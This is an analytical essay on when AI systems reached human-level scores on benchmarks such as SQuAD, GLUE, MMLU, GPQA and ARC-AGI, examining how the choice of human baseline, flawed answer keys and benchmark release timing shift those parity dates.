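AI passed the human baseline on SQuAD 2.0 nine months after the benchmark's release. The benchmark includes unanswerable questions to catch systems that always guess. BERT, a Google language model that other teams could adapt to their own tasks, appeared four months after the benchmark. In March 2019, a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology (HIT) and the company iFLYTEK used an adapted version of BERT to beat the human score under both scoring rules.

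GLUE's creators had judged the benchmark to be "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods", according to Kiela and colleagues. It had no human score at first. In 2019 Samuel Bowman, one of the creators, and a colleague trained crowd workers on each exercise and estimated the human score at 87.1. Within about a month XLNet, a model from Carnegie Mellon and Google, scored 88.4, and Microsoft's MT-DNN also passed the human score at around the same time. The gap between AI and human level was unknown for most of the 14 months between GLUE's release and parity.

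AI took 20 months to reach the human baseline on SuperGLUE, longer than the 14 months it took on GLUE. This contradicts the often repeated claim, made by Contextual AI among others, that SuperGLUE saturated even faster than GLUE. Google's T5 scored 88.9 in October 2019, five months after the benchmark's release, against a human score of 89.8. Closing that gap took another 15 months, until Microsoft's DeBERTa and a Google system both passed the human score in the first week of January 2021. If T5's score counts as close enough, the time falls to five months and SuperGLUE did saturate faster than GLUE.

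AI reached the human baseline of 95.6% on HellaSwag in October 2022, when CompassMTL scored about 96%. CompassMTL was smaller than GPT-4 and had been trained on dozens of related tasks, including HellaSwag itself. The table uses this result because specialised systems count towards the frontier score. Many accounts instead use the date of GPT-4's score in March 2023, which was 95.3%, just below the baseline.

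### Schoolwork and examinations

Some human baselines rest on little data. When OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, in October 2021, it reported that a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 had scored 60% on a test from the dataset, while its own system scored 55%. Google's language models had passed 60% by spring 2022, when researchers had them solve each problem several times and used the most common answer. Most adults would expect to score far above 60% on such problems, so an analyst who wants an adult baseline has to assume one.

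Flawed questions add to the problem. Stanford HAI cites a review that found an invalid-question rate of 42% on GSM8K, the highest of nine benchmarks. The axis of the accompanying chart is labeled "Precision@50", which suggests that 42% is the share of invalid questions among the 50 that a statistical filter ranked most suspicious, not the share in the whole test. Even so, errors in the answer key limit the score that either a person or a model can reach.

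The paper that introduced MATH, a set of competition problems, reports that six people each attempted 20 problems in an hour without a calculator. A participant who disliked mathematics solved eight. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 and missed the other two because of arithmetic errors. The table uses the medallist's 90%, which OpenAI's o1 passed in September 2024 on a 500-problem subset. Using the lowest score, 40%, would move the date back to June 2022, when Google's Minerva scored 50%.

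Under the rule, AI reached the human baseline on MMLU in December 2023, when Google announced that Gemini Ultra was the first model to beat human experts, with 90.0% against 89.8%. The margin is about 30 questions out of some 14,000. The score also depended on having the model answer each question 32 times and using the majority answer if enough attempts agreed. With the usual method of five worked examples and a single answer, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's 86.4%. OpenAI's o1 passed 90% without voting in September 2024, which is the better date for what a user would have seen.

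GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of GPQA, with 198 questions that expert reviewers tended to get right and non-experts tended to get wrong. Selecting questions that experts can answer raises the experts' score, which is why Stanford HAI's human baseline for this subset, 81.2%, is higher than the baselines for wider sets of GPQA questions. OpenAI's o3 was the first model to reach that baseline, in December 2024. OpenAI had already claimed in September 2024 that o1 reached human level, based on a score of about 70% from experts it had recruited itself. By the end of 2025, the best AI score was 93%.

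AI passed the average human score on BIG-Bench Hard in the same paper that introduced it, so the benchmark's time to parity is zero. It consists of 23 tasks on which earlier language models had done no better than the average person. OpenAI's Codex averaged 73.9% when asked to write out its reasoning before answering, compared with 67.7% for the average person who had tried the tasks. A Contextual AI chart nevertheless showed BIG-Bench Hard as the only test on which AI was clearly behind in 2023, probably because it compared AI with the best human rater on each task. Those raters averaged 94.4%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came within about 1.5 points of that score in June 2024, so if AI has passed this stricter baseline, it did so in 2024 or later.

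OpenAI published no human score with HumanEval, which checks short programs by running them. A good programmer with time to test the code would presumably get nearly everything right, but that is an assumption. The date on which AI matched programmers would depend on whether the assumed score was 90%, 95% or 100%, so the table leaves the cell empty.

### Puzzles and computer use

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to be easy for people and hard for machines. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the foundation that runs the tests, reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a similar hidden set in December 2024, and 87.5% with far more computing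 power. Both scores were above the 64.2% average that Morris and colleagues use, but below those of the two testers. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the testers in February 2026. Of the benchmarks in the table on which AI has reached the human baseline since 2018, this one took the longest.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal as well as the rules. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, who were not chosen for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. Because this leaves out people who gave up, the baseline on hard levels is better than a typical player would manage.

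On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra that lead to different conclusions about human parity. The scores came from different harnesses, the software that shows a model the state of the game and passes on its moves. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes a model chooses to write down. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize wrote that by this measure Astra had matched and surpassed human parity.

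OpenAI had argued for such settings before it had a model that could pass the test. Its July 2026 post, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game with the same two features switched on. No frontier model had got past the first level of that game under the official harness.

The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models with each other, and ARC Prize says a future general AI ought to succeed under it. For comparing AI with people, the other harness seems at least as fair, because human players don't forget their train of thought after each move. The table therefore dates the crossing to September 2026. Under the Standard harness, ARC-AGI-3 would still be censored. The best Standard score by late November was 70.3%, from GPT-6.2 Astra, according to ARC Prize figures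 that thezvi reproduces in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

ARC Prize rules out a third kind of result, from runs in which Astra could write and run its own programs. Astra built maze solvers and search tools for individual games. The human players had no such tools, not even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those runs as the combined performance of a model and its software.

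OSWorld measures whether an AI agent can carry out tasks on an ordinary computer, such as editing files or moving data between applications. Computer science students completed about 72% of its 369 tasks. Stanford HAI reported in its 2026 index that AI was still six points short, at 66.3%, a score set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026 Anthropic announced 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is about one task more than the students completed. However, Opus 4.6 was tested on a revised edition of the benchmark, in which the maintainers had repaired faulty tasks, while the students had worked on the original. Discounting Anthropic's result would move the date at which AI reached the human baseline by only a few weeks, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75% a month later.

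### Where AI still trails

The second table lists tests on which the best AI score was below the human score when last reported. It includes Humanity's Sixth Sense, a visual test that came out too late for the main table.

| Benchmark | Best AI score | Human score | Date of AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | 100% | Nov 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 70.3% | 100% | Nov 2026 |
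| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 53.6% | 93.1% | Oct 2026 |
| ClockBench | 66.7% | 89.1% | Sep 2026 |
| SimpleBench | Just under 80% | 83.7% | Early 2026 |
| WebArena | 74.3% | 78.2% | Early 2026 |

The last two rows may be out of date. SimpleBench is a set of questions with everyday catches, and WebArena tests agents on copies of real websites. Companies have released several stronger models since those scores appeared, and gaps of about four points have often closed within months, so AI may already have reached the human baseline on one or both.

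AI may never be able to pass the published human baseline on ARC-AGI-2, which is 100%. No individual scored 100%. The designers gave each task to between two and ten people and kept only those that at least two had solved, so a task that eight out of ten people failed would still count as solved. The average tester scored around 60%, and AI was well beyond that by February 2026, when Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%. The benchmark therefore has a crossing date if the baseline is the average tester, but it is censored if the baseline is 100%, which AI has not yet reached.

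ClockBench is a clearer case. Its creator, Alek Safar, drew 180 analogue clock faces and compared eleven models with five people. He allowed a larger margin of error on clocks with only an hour hand, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. When the benchmark launched in September 2025, people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, while the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3%. By March 2026 the best model score was 50.6%. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) gives a best score of 66.7% in September, still below the human score.

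Progress has slowed, from 37 points in the first six months to 16 in the next six. If the slower pace continued, AI would match people in the spring or summer of 2027, though scores on a test like this tend to jump when a company trains for it. According to Stanford HAI, people who misread a clock were typically off by three minutes, while the models were off by one to three hours. Reported human scores also vary slightly. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the project's own site, lists 90.7%, and Stanford HAI gives both 90.1% and 90.7%, but the difference doesn't matter while AI is more than 20 points behind.

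The widest measured gap in the table is on Humanity's Sixth Sense, which Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian built to test what people notice without effort. It has 522 questions about pictures and short videos. One is whether a car will fit through a gap between parked cars, and another is who in a room holds the unspoken authority. *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% and that the median of 25 models was 30.9%. Astra had matched people on ARC-AGI-3 only a month earlier. Of more than 8,500 wrong answers, 94% came from failing to see something in the image and 5% from faulty reasoning. Letting models reason for longer didn't help and sometimes made them worse.

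Robots are further behind, but the tests lack human scores, so they can't show when robots reach human level. On BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulation of household chores that people said they would like robots to do, the winning team in a 2025 competition fully completed 12.4% of tasks. The AI Index's figure of 12% for "real" household tasks comes from this result, although the homes were simulated. On RLBench, a simpler simulated test in which a robot arm picks up and stacks objects, the best success rate rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4% in 2025. A score of 100% on RLBench is not a safe stand-in for human level, because people don't control a simulated arm perfectly either.

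A newer test doesn't fill the gap. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial jobs. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra led with 71 points out of 100 and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models steered the robot around a warehouse perfectly, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed a total of five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The points include partial credit and measure how much of the job got done, so a score of 71 doesn't mean 71% of what a person would achieve.

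## Whose performance counts as human, and how far does that move the dates?

The parity dates above are based on comparisons with very different people: schoolchildren on GSM8K, a single Olympiad gold medallist on MATH, and average raters on BIG-Bench Hard. Many benchmarks have more than one published human score, so choosing a different one can move the parity date even if the test and the AI results stay the same.

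### Three tests with several dates each

The table lists competing human scores for three benchmarks and the first AI system to reach each score. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, collected most of these human scores from earlier studies.

| Benchmark | Group of people | Their score | First AI at or above it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level people from other fields | 21.9% | GPT-4 | At release, Nov 2023 |
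| GPQA Diamond | Experts recruited by OpenAI | 69.7% | OpenAI's o1 | Sep 2024 |
| GPQA Diamond | Experts in the original study | 81.2% | OpenAI's o3 | Dec 2024 |
| MMLU | Crowd workers | 34.5% | GPT-3 | At release, Sep 2020 |
| MMLU | Experts (an estimate) | 89.8% | Google's Gemini Ultra | Dec 2023 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Average crowd worker, evaluation puzzles | 64.2% | OpenAI's o3 preview | Dec 2024 |
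| ARC-AGI-1 | Average crowd worker, as ARC Prize lists it | 77% | OpenAI's o3 preview | Dec 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | The better of two testers | 98% | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 |

The lowest human score on GPQA Diamond, 21.9%, came from people who had PhDs or were working towards them, but in a different field from the question. Random guessing among the four options would average 25%. A low score was almost guaranteed because Diamond favours questions that non-experts got wrong. A program that guessed would have matched that score, so the date when AI passed it is meaningless.

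The two expert scores differ by 11.5 points, but AI covered that distance in the three months between o1 and o3. The choice of expert score therefore hardly changes the date at which AI reached human level on this benchmark.

On MMLU, the choice of human group moves the date by more than three years. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) reported that people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk got 34.5% of the questions right. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in the same paper, so AI was ahead of this group from the start. The 89.8% for experts is an estimate, not a score on MMLU. The researchers based it on the marks of candidates at the 95th percentile of the real exams behind their questions, such as about 87% on the US medical licensing exams, and made "an educated guess" where they had no figures.

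For 39 months, AI was above one human baseline on MMLU and below the other. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported in March 2022 that DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.6%, nearly double the crowd workers' score and 22 points below the experts'. Few people seem to have known about the lower baseline. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), a team tested people on MMLU questions, believing that nobody had done so before.

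ARC-AGI-1 has the best-documented human average. For *H-ARC* (2024), LeGris, Vong and colleagues gave the puzzles to 1,729 people online. On the public evaluation set, the average was 47.8% after one attempt, 60.2% after two and 64.2% after three. ARC Prize gives AI two attempts, so 60.2% is the fairer comparison, although most writers quote 64.2%. About a quarter of the people given the evaluation set dropped out early. The three-attempt average would be 55.9% if they had failed every puzzle they skipped, and 68.9% if they had solved them all.

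None of this changes the parity date, because AI scores passed the whole range at once. The best AI score that LeGris and colleagues listed in September 2024 was 42%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview of o3 scored 82.8% on the same public puzzles on 20 December. On the hidden set, the preview beat the 77% average only when it used 172 times the normal computing power. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April was a different version.

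ARC Prize at first used a much higher human average. In the *Day 1 Update*, the organisers admitted that they had wrongly equated their 85% prize target with average human performance on the evaluation puzzles. Until then, researchers had tested people only on the easier training puzzles.

The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* points out that the 98% at the other end is one person's score, though ARC Prize's leaderboard attributes it to a "Human Panel". The Policy Lab's list gives the same figure for both a committee of average people and a committee of science graduates. The two original testers solved every puzzle between them, so a true panel score would be 100%, above Gemini's 98%.

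The same post shows that such labels can mislead an analyst comparing two tests. The leaderboard's human score rises from 98% on ARC-AGI-1 to 100% on ARC-AGI-2, even though the newer puzzles are harder for people. On the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, an average of about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each one solved it, so the average human score was 53% or lower. AI passed that average around the end of 2025.

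### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts has tried to measure directly how long AI takes to cross the range of human ability. Its researchers pick a low and a high level of human performance in one domain, find the year a machine first reached each, and count the years between them.

| Domain | Beginner level | Top level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
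| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Chess has the clearest thresholds because players have numerical ratings. A beginner has about 800 points on the Elo scale, and the highest-rated player in history reached 2882. Katja Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) dates the lower threshold to 1957 and the upper one to 2006, when a program called Rybka was rated 2902. That is a span of 49 years. Grace didn't use the 1997 win by IBM's computer over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall. Counting that win would cut the span to 40 years. The 1957 date comes from an unsourced chart by Moravec. Another unsourced chart shows a machine above 1000 points in about 1950, which would stretch the span to 56 years.

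The early evidence for Go is no better, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) has to rely on informed guesses about how well the first programs played. The date when AI passed the best human has to be inferred from odds, because DeepMind's AlphaGo played only three games when it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. That October, DeepMind revealed a new version that had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100, which is odds of about 8 to 1. Elo ratings assume that odds multiply along a chain of players, so the new version would have been level with Ke Jie even if the May version's odds against him were only 1 to 8, or an 11% chance in each game. It is safe to assume the May version's chance was at least that high, since it had just won the match.

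AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) bases its lower date on a 1956 television demonstration of a program whose strength nobody recorded. Its upper date is the date of a match between the program Chinook and the champion, Marion Tinsley. Chinook drew six games with Tinsley before illness forced him to withdraw, and it never beat him.

*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases its lower date for StarCraft, a strategy video game, on private conversations. That date is for the original game, while the upper date is for its sequel, StarCraft II. The human player used for the upper date was a strong professional who finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit, so the span does not reach the level of the best player. Korzekwa's own dates are also 20 years apart, not 21.

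The ImageNet span is short enough that the choice of beginner matters. AI Impacts set the beginner level at the median score of five untrained people, who had no time limit and scored between 74% and 89%. AI would have taken about four years to reach the trained annotator's level from the lowest of these scores, and one or two years from the highest.

The method does not work in some domains. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson studied programs that look for a diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. She could not find a beginner level because researchers had compared the programs only with ophthalmologists. There was also no single score to compare. A program built around 1996 caught 88% of cases when the doctors caught 82% on average, but it correctly cleared only 84% of healthy eyes when they cleared 95%. Johnson estimates that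 programs took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, though the dates she gives, 1996 and 2016, are 20 years apart. A follow-up project, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, also lacked beginner and average scores and changed its focus partly for that reason.

Even with generous allowance for error, AI took longer to go from beginner to champion level in the four games than the whole period covered by the main table of parity dates, which runs from February 2012 to September 2026. Switching the human baseline for chess from beginners to champions could therefore change the gap between chess and speech recognition more than replacing speech recognition with almost any other domain in that table.

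The choice of human level also changes the spread of dates within AI Impacts' five domains. With 1987 as the beginner date for Go, the beginner dates run from 1956 to 2012, a range of 56 years with a standard deviation of 22. The top-level dates run from 1994 to 2018, a range of 24 years with a standard deviation of nine. AI looks more than twice as uneven against beginners as against champions. Part of the difference is an artefact, because StarCraft came out in 1998 and no AI could have beaten a beginner at it earlier.

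The corresponding spans on recent tests are much shorter: 13 months on GPQA Diamond, 39 on MMLU and 14 on ARC-AGI-1. The first two are minimums, because AI had already passed the lower group when the tests came out. Both tests are also written exams, which may cover much less of the human range than the gap between a novice and a world champion does.

### How baselines go wrong

If the human baseline is too low, the estimated date of parity will be too early, and vice versa. The date shifts by roughly the error in the baseline divided by the rate at which AI scores are rising near that level. On GPQA, AI gained about 3.7 points a month, so a one-point error moves the date by about a week. On SuperGLUE, the best score rose from 88.9 to 90.3 in 15 months, so a one-point error moves the date by nearly a year.

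Errors of that size are quite likely on SuperGLUE, a test of natural language understanding (NLU). In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) traced the human scores for SuperGLUE and SQuAD. They found that on almost all of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, people had answered only a sample of the questions given to the machines. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the sample was 100 questions, or 3% of the test. People scored 89.0% and the best system 92.4%. The standard error of a score of 89% on 100 questions is about 3.1 points, so the whole 3.4-point lead could be due to chance in which questions were sampled.

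Low pay and haste probably lower some human scores. The crowd workers on ReCoRD, a reading task in SuperGLUE, earned an average of $3.60 an hour. The guidance for SQuAD 1.1 was to answer five questions every two minutes. On MultiRC, another reading task, the annotators got 18.2% of true-or-false judgements wrong, and nobody published their pay. Declerck and colleagues suspect that pay explains part of these errors, but they didn't give the same test to better-paid people.

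Higher pay isn't enough if people can earn it by skipping questions. ARC Prize paid its ARC-AGI-2 testers a fee for turning up, plus $5 for each task they solved. The testers had 90 minutes rather than a fixed list of tasks, so according to the LessWrong post, they could earn the most by giving up quickly on anything hard.

Errors in answer keys also favour machines. Declerck and colleagues found a BoolQ question that asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage says shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the official answer is yes. In a MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion, "Mass of the object" counts as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. A careful person loses marks on such questions, while a system trained on thousands of examples from the same source can learn the quirks of the people who wrote them.

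Comparing AI with people who lack the relevant knowledge can produce parity on the day a benchmark is released. *MMWorld* (2024), which tests understanding of videos from many disciplines, hired students to answer part of the test. They did no better than GPT-4V and Gemini Pro, the leading models of the time, which the paper attributes to the specialised knowledge the questions demand. The time to parity would be zero with the students as the baseline, but might be years with specialists in each subject.

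Combining people's answers has the opposite effect. If five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote among them is right 94% of the time. The human score of 95.6% on HellaSwag is a majority vote among five crowd workers, each of whom would need to be right only 82% of the time if their mistakes were independent. People tend to miss the same questions, so individual scores were probably higher, but the vote still sets a harder target than a single person would. Hendrycks and colleagues described models as already nearing human level on HellaSwag in September 2020. With an individual baseline, parity could easily have come a year or more before October 2022, the date in the main table.

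FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, has a still more generous human score. The Policy Lab's list gives 35%, which no single person or team scored. That figure counts every problem that at least one of several teams solved in a four-and-a-half-hour contest. About 40 undergraduates and specialists took part, and they could use the internet.

Even a careful human score may come from conditions that no machine faced. OpenAI's o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle in its expensive setting and had trained on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. People in the study by LeGris and colleagues had three attempts and one practice puzzle. Earlier exposure to the questions can greatly affect a score. Declerck and colleagues cite a test in which a language model's accuracy on factual questions fell from 76% to under 2% when neither the question nor its answer was in its training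 data.

They concluded in 2023 that there was no real evidence of superhuman language understanding, but also that nobody could claim people were still better. AI's score on SuperGLUE did pass the published human score, however, and a parity date depends only on the score. Errors of a few points are a harder problem for dating, because they do the most damage when AI is close to the human level, as it always is on its parity date.

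Wei and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about newer models. They reviewed 115 studies with human baselines and found the methods neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI. They drew up a checklist for future studies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, has similar requirements. Under it, developers should state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI's. MMLU's expert score would fail the first requirement because nobody took the test.

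### Reporting a low and a high baseline

Better studies will take years, and they can't recover the missing baselines of old tests. In the meantime, an analyst can measure every benchmark against two levels of human performance and publish both spreads of dates. The low level should be a typical person without special training, and the high level an expert or the best documented individual. Every benchmark needs a human score at both levels, or the two spreads will cover different tests.

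With the three benchmarks in the first table, the low-baseline dates are September 2020 for MMLU, November 2023 for GPQA Diamond and December 2024 for ARC-AGI-1. The range is 51 months and the standard deviation 22. The high-baseline dates are December 2023, December 2024 and February 2026, which gives a range of 26 months and a standard deviation of 11. (GPQA Diamond's low score is a poor stand-in for a typical person, but any score near chance would give the same date.)

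Mixing levels of human performance across benchmarks makes the range of dates almost arbitrary. With the same tests and models, the range is 12 months if human level means experts on MMLU and GPQA Diamond but average crowd workers on ARC-AGI-1. It is 65 months if human level means crowd workers on MMLU but the best tester on ARC-AGI-1.

A change in the spread over time is convincing only if it appears with both the low and the high human baseline. A high baseline will also leave more benchmarks censored, meaning AI has not yet reached the baseline. If the set included ARC-AGI-2, the low-baseline range would be about 63 months, because AI passed the average tester around the end of 2025. The high-baseline range would be at least 35 months as of November 2026, because no system had yet scored 100%.

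## How do benchmark release dates bias the picture?

A parity date is the sum of two numbers:

parity date = release date + time to parity

Choosing a different human baseline changes the time to parity but not the benchmark's release date, which depends on when somebody decided to build the test and how long the work took.

Both numbers contribute to the spread of parity dates, and so does the relationship between them. If P is the parity date, R the release date and T the time to parity, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) are related by

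Var(P) = Var(R) + Var(T) + 2 Cov(R, T)

The last term, the covariance, is negative when newer tests tend to reach parity faster. On Meta AI's figures for MNIST, ImageNet and GLUE, the variance is 66.9 for release dates (R) and 50.9 for times to parity (T), and twice the covariance is −114.9, so the variance of the parity dates (P) is only 2.9. The standard deviation is 8.2 years for release dates, 7.1 years for times to parity and 1.7 years for parity dates. The parity dates are close together because the oldest test took the longest to reach parity and the newest took the least time.

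The main table of parity dates shows a weaker version of this pattern. For the 16 benchmarks with a parity date, the standard deviation is about 9.0 years for release dates, 6.1 for times from release to parity and 4.1 for parity dates. The covariance between release date and time to parity is therefore negative, meaning that AI tended to reach parity faster on newer benchmarks. Accelerating AI progress could explain this, but so could the way people build and count tests, even if AI improved at a constant rate.

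### When a test arrives late

Suppose AI starts from zero in two domains and gains 10 points a year in both. People score 100 points in the first domain and 140 in the second, so AI matches them in years 10 and 14. If the test for the first domain appears in year 0 and the test for the second in year 12, AI reaches human level ten years after the first test's release and two years after the second's. The second time is shorter because AI had already gained 120 of the 140 points before the test existed, but someone who looked only at those times would think AI had become five times as fast.

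The parity dates are still four years apart, because releasing a test late doesn't change when AI matches people. But if the test comes out after AI has matched people, the recorded parity date is the test's release date. For example, if the second test comes out in year 20, AI passes it on the first day, and the recorded gap between the domains is ten years instead of four.

AI matched the trained annotator about six years after the ImageNet collection's release in 2009, but researchers had been working on image classification for much longer. AI Impacts mentions Pascal VOC, a similar contest that began in 2005, and LeNet, a 1998 neural network for classifying images.

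| Start of the count | Year | Years until parity in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 1998 | 17 |
| Pascal VOC | 2005 | 10 |
| ImageNet's release | 2009 | 6 |

By the first ImageNet contest, in 2010, AI was already fairly close to the performance of untrained people. The best entry got 28.2% of images wrong, compared with a median of 19% for the five people AI Impacts tested. Counting from each benchmark's release, AI took less than half as long to reach human level on ImageNet's photographs as on MNIST's digits. If the count for photographs starts in 1998 instead, they took 17 years, three years longer than the digits. The earlier start is also imperfect, because those 17 years include work on an easier task, LeNet's reading of digits.

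Tests may now be arriving later because they take longer to build. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked with METR to develop a programming benchmark called MirrorCode. Models have to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a working copy whose code they can't see. Tom Adamczewski, who did much of the work, said on Epoch AI's podcast that he had expected the benchmark to be very hard, but AI had saturated many of the early tasks before its release. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that this could become common.

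The longer a benchmark takes to build, the shorter its time to parity, even if AI progresses no faster. Suppose AI will match people at some task 12 months after a team starts writing a test for it. The time to parity is nine months if the team finishes the test in three months, but only one month if it finishes in 11.

### When the slow cases are still missing

Suppose every cohort of benchmarks contains four tests, and AI takes one, three, six and ten years to match people on them. An observer in 2026 who averages the times recorded so far will still find a steep fall from older cohorts to newer ones, because AI will not yet have matched people on the slower tests in recent cohorts.

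| Cohort | Times recorded by 2026 | Times still to come | Mean of recorded times | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1, 3, 6, 10 | None | 5.0 | 9 |
| 2020 | 1, 3, 6 | 10 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 2024 | 1 | 3, 6, 10 | 1.0 | 0 |

The recorded range also shrinks, from nine years to zero. AI can't have taken more than two years to pass a two-year-old test, so the recorded times for a cohort can't differ by more than the cohort's age. The same limit applies to parity dates, because all the tests in a cohort have the same release date. AI will therefore always seem to have reached human level in a young cohort's domains at nearly the same time.

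This limit also produces a negative covariance between release date and time to parity. In 2026, the recorded time to parity could be as long as 28 years for a test from 1998, but at most two years for a test from 2024. The average therefore includes slow tests from the older group but not from the newer one.

A single slow benchmark can change the average and range of times to parity. The main table gives parity dates for eight benchmarks released between 2018 and 2021. By January 2026, AI had reached parity on seven of them, taking 2.1 years on average and 3.5 years at most, but it had not yet matched the two human testers on ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched them a month later, 6.3 years after the benchmark's release, which raised the average to 2.6 years and the range from 3.0 years to 5.8. If AI takes as long on a benchmark from 2024, that benchmark won't have a parity date until at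 least 2030.

Differences in benchmark age can also make one domain look harder than another. Akhtar and colleagues found that multilingual benchmarks were saturated less often than English-only ones, but concluded that this was largely because the multilingual benchmarks were newer. They were 32.9 months old on average, compared with 48.9 months for the English ones.

### When designers aim at current models

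The invented cohorts are all equally hard, but real designers usually set the difficulty of a new test by looking at what the best models can do at the time.

HellaSwag is a well-documented example. Its predecessor, *SWAG* (2018), tested whether models could pick which of four endings best continued a described scene. People scored 88% and the best models at first scored below 60%, but Google's BERT reached 86% within months. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) found that BERT could do most of this without understanding the scenes. It scored 86.7% with the full question, 74.8% with only the endings, and 60.4% when the words in those endings were also shuffled. Guessing would score 25%. A language model had written the wrong endings, and BERT had apparently learned to recognise its style.

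Zellers and colleagues then made a harder test, HellaSwag, using adversarial filtering, as they had for SWAG. In this method, a language model writes many wrong endings for each scene. The researchers train a classifier on part of the data to tell the real endings from the machine-written ones, then replace the wrong endings it spots easily with ones that fool it. They repeat this with a new classifier each time until its accuracy stops falling. For HellaSwag, they used BERT as the classifier and a stronger language model, OpenAI's GPT, to write the endings.

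The researchers also filtered the test to keep it easy for people. On scenes taken from video captions, people at first picked the right ending only 60% of the time. Crowd workers marked the machine-written endings that seemed realistic, and replacing those endings raised human accuracy to 94%. The researchers then kept the scenes on which the workers agreed most.

People scored 95.6% on HellaSwag, the test that replaced SWAG, and the larger version of BERT scored 47.3%. The gap was 48 points, up from about two on SWAG, although neither people nor BERT had become better or worse at understanding everyday scenes. An analyst using SWAG would put AI almost level with people in October 2018, while one using HellaSwag would say AI reached human level in October 2022. Replacing SWAG was reasonable because models could exploit its flaws, but the size of the new gap depended on how the researchers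 filtered the questions.

Benchmark designers now routinely start with a large gap between AI and human performance. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual recipe for a reasoning test as text-only tasks that are easy to grade, that experts can do in several hours and that AI does worse than experts. The essay calls this recipe obsolete because models have saturated so many such tests. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) reports advice from Ofir Press, a creator of the programming benchmark SWE-bench, that leading models should score between 0.1% and 10% when a benchmark launches. He considers a test dead if they already score 80%.

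Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, applied this principle to each question. They tested every submission on leading models before human review and rejected those the models answered correctly. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed on about 13,000 of them. The final exam has 2,500 questions.

BIG-Bench Hard went through a similar selection. Its designers started with 204 tasks, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that one of their rules was to drop any task on which the best model had already beaten the average human rater. This rule removed the tasks on which AI had reached human level earliest.

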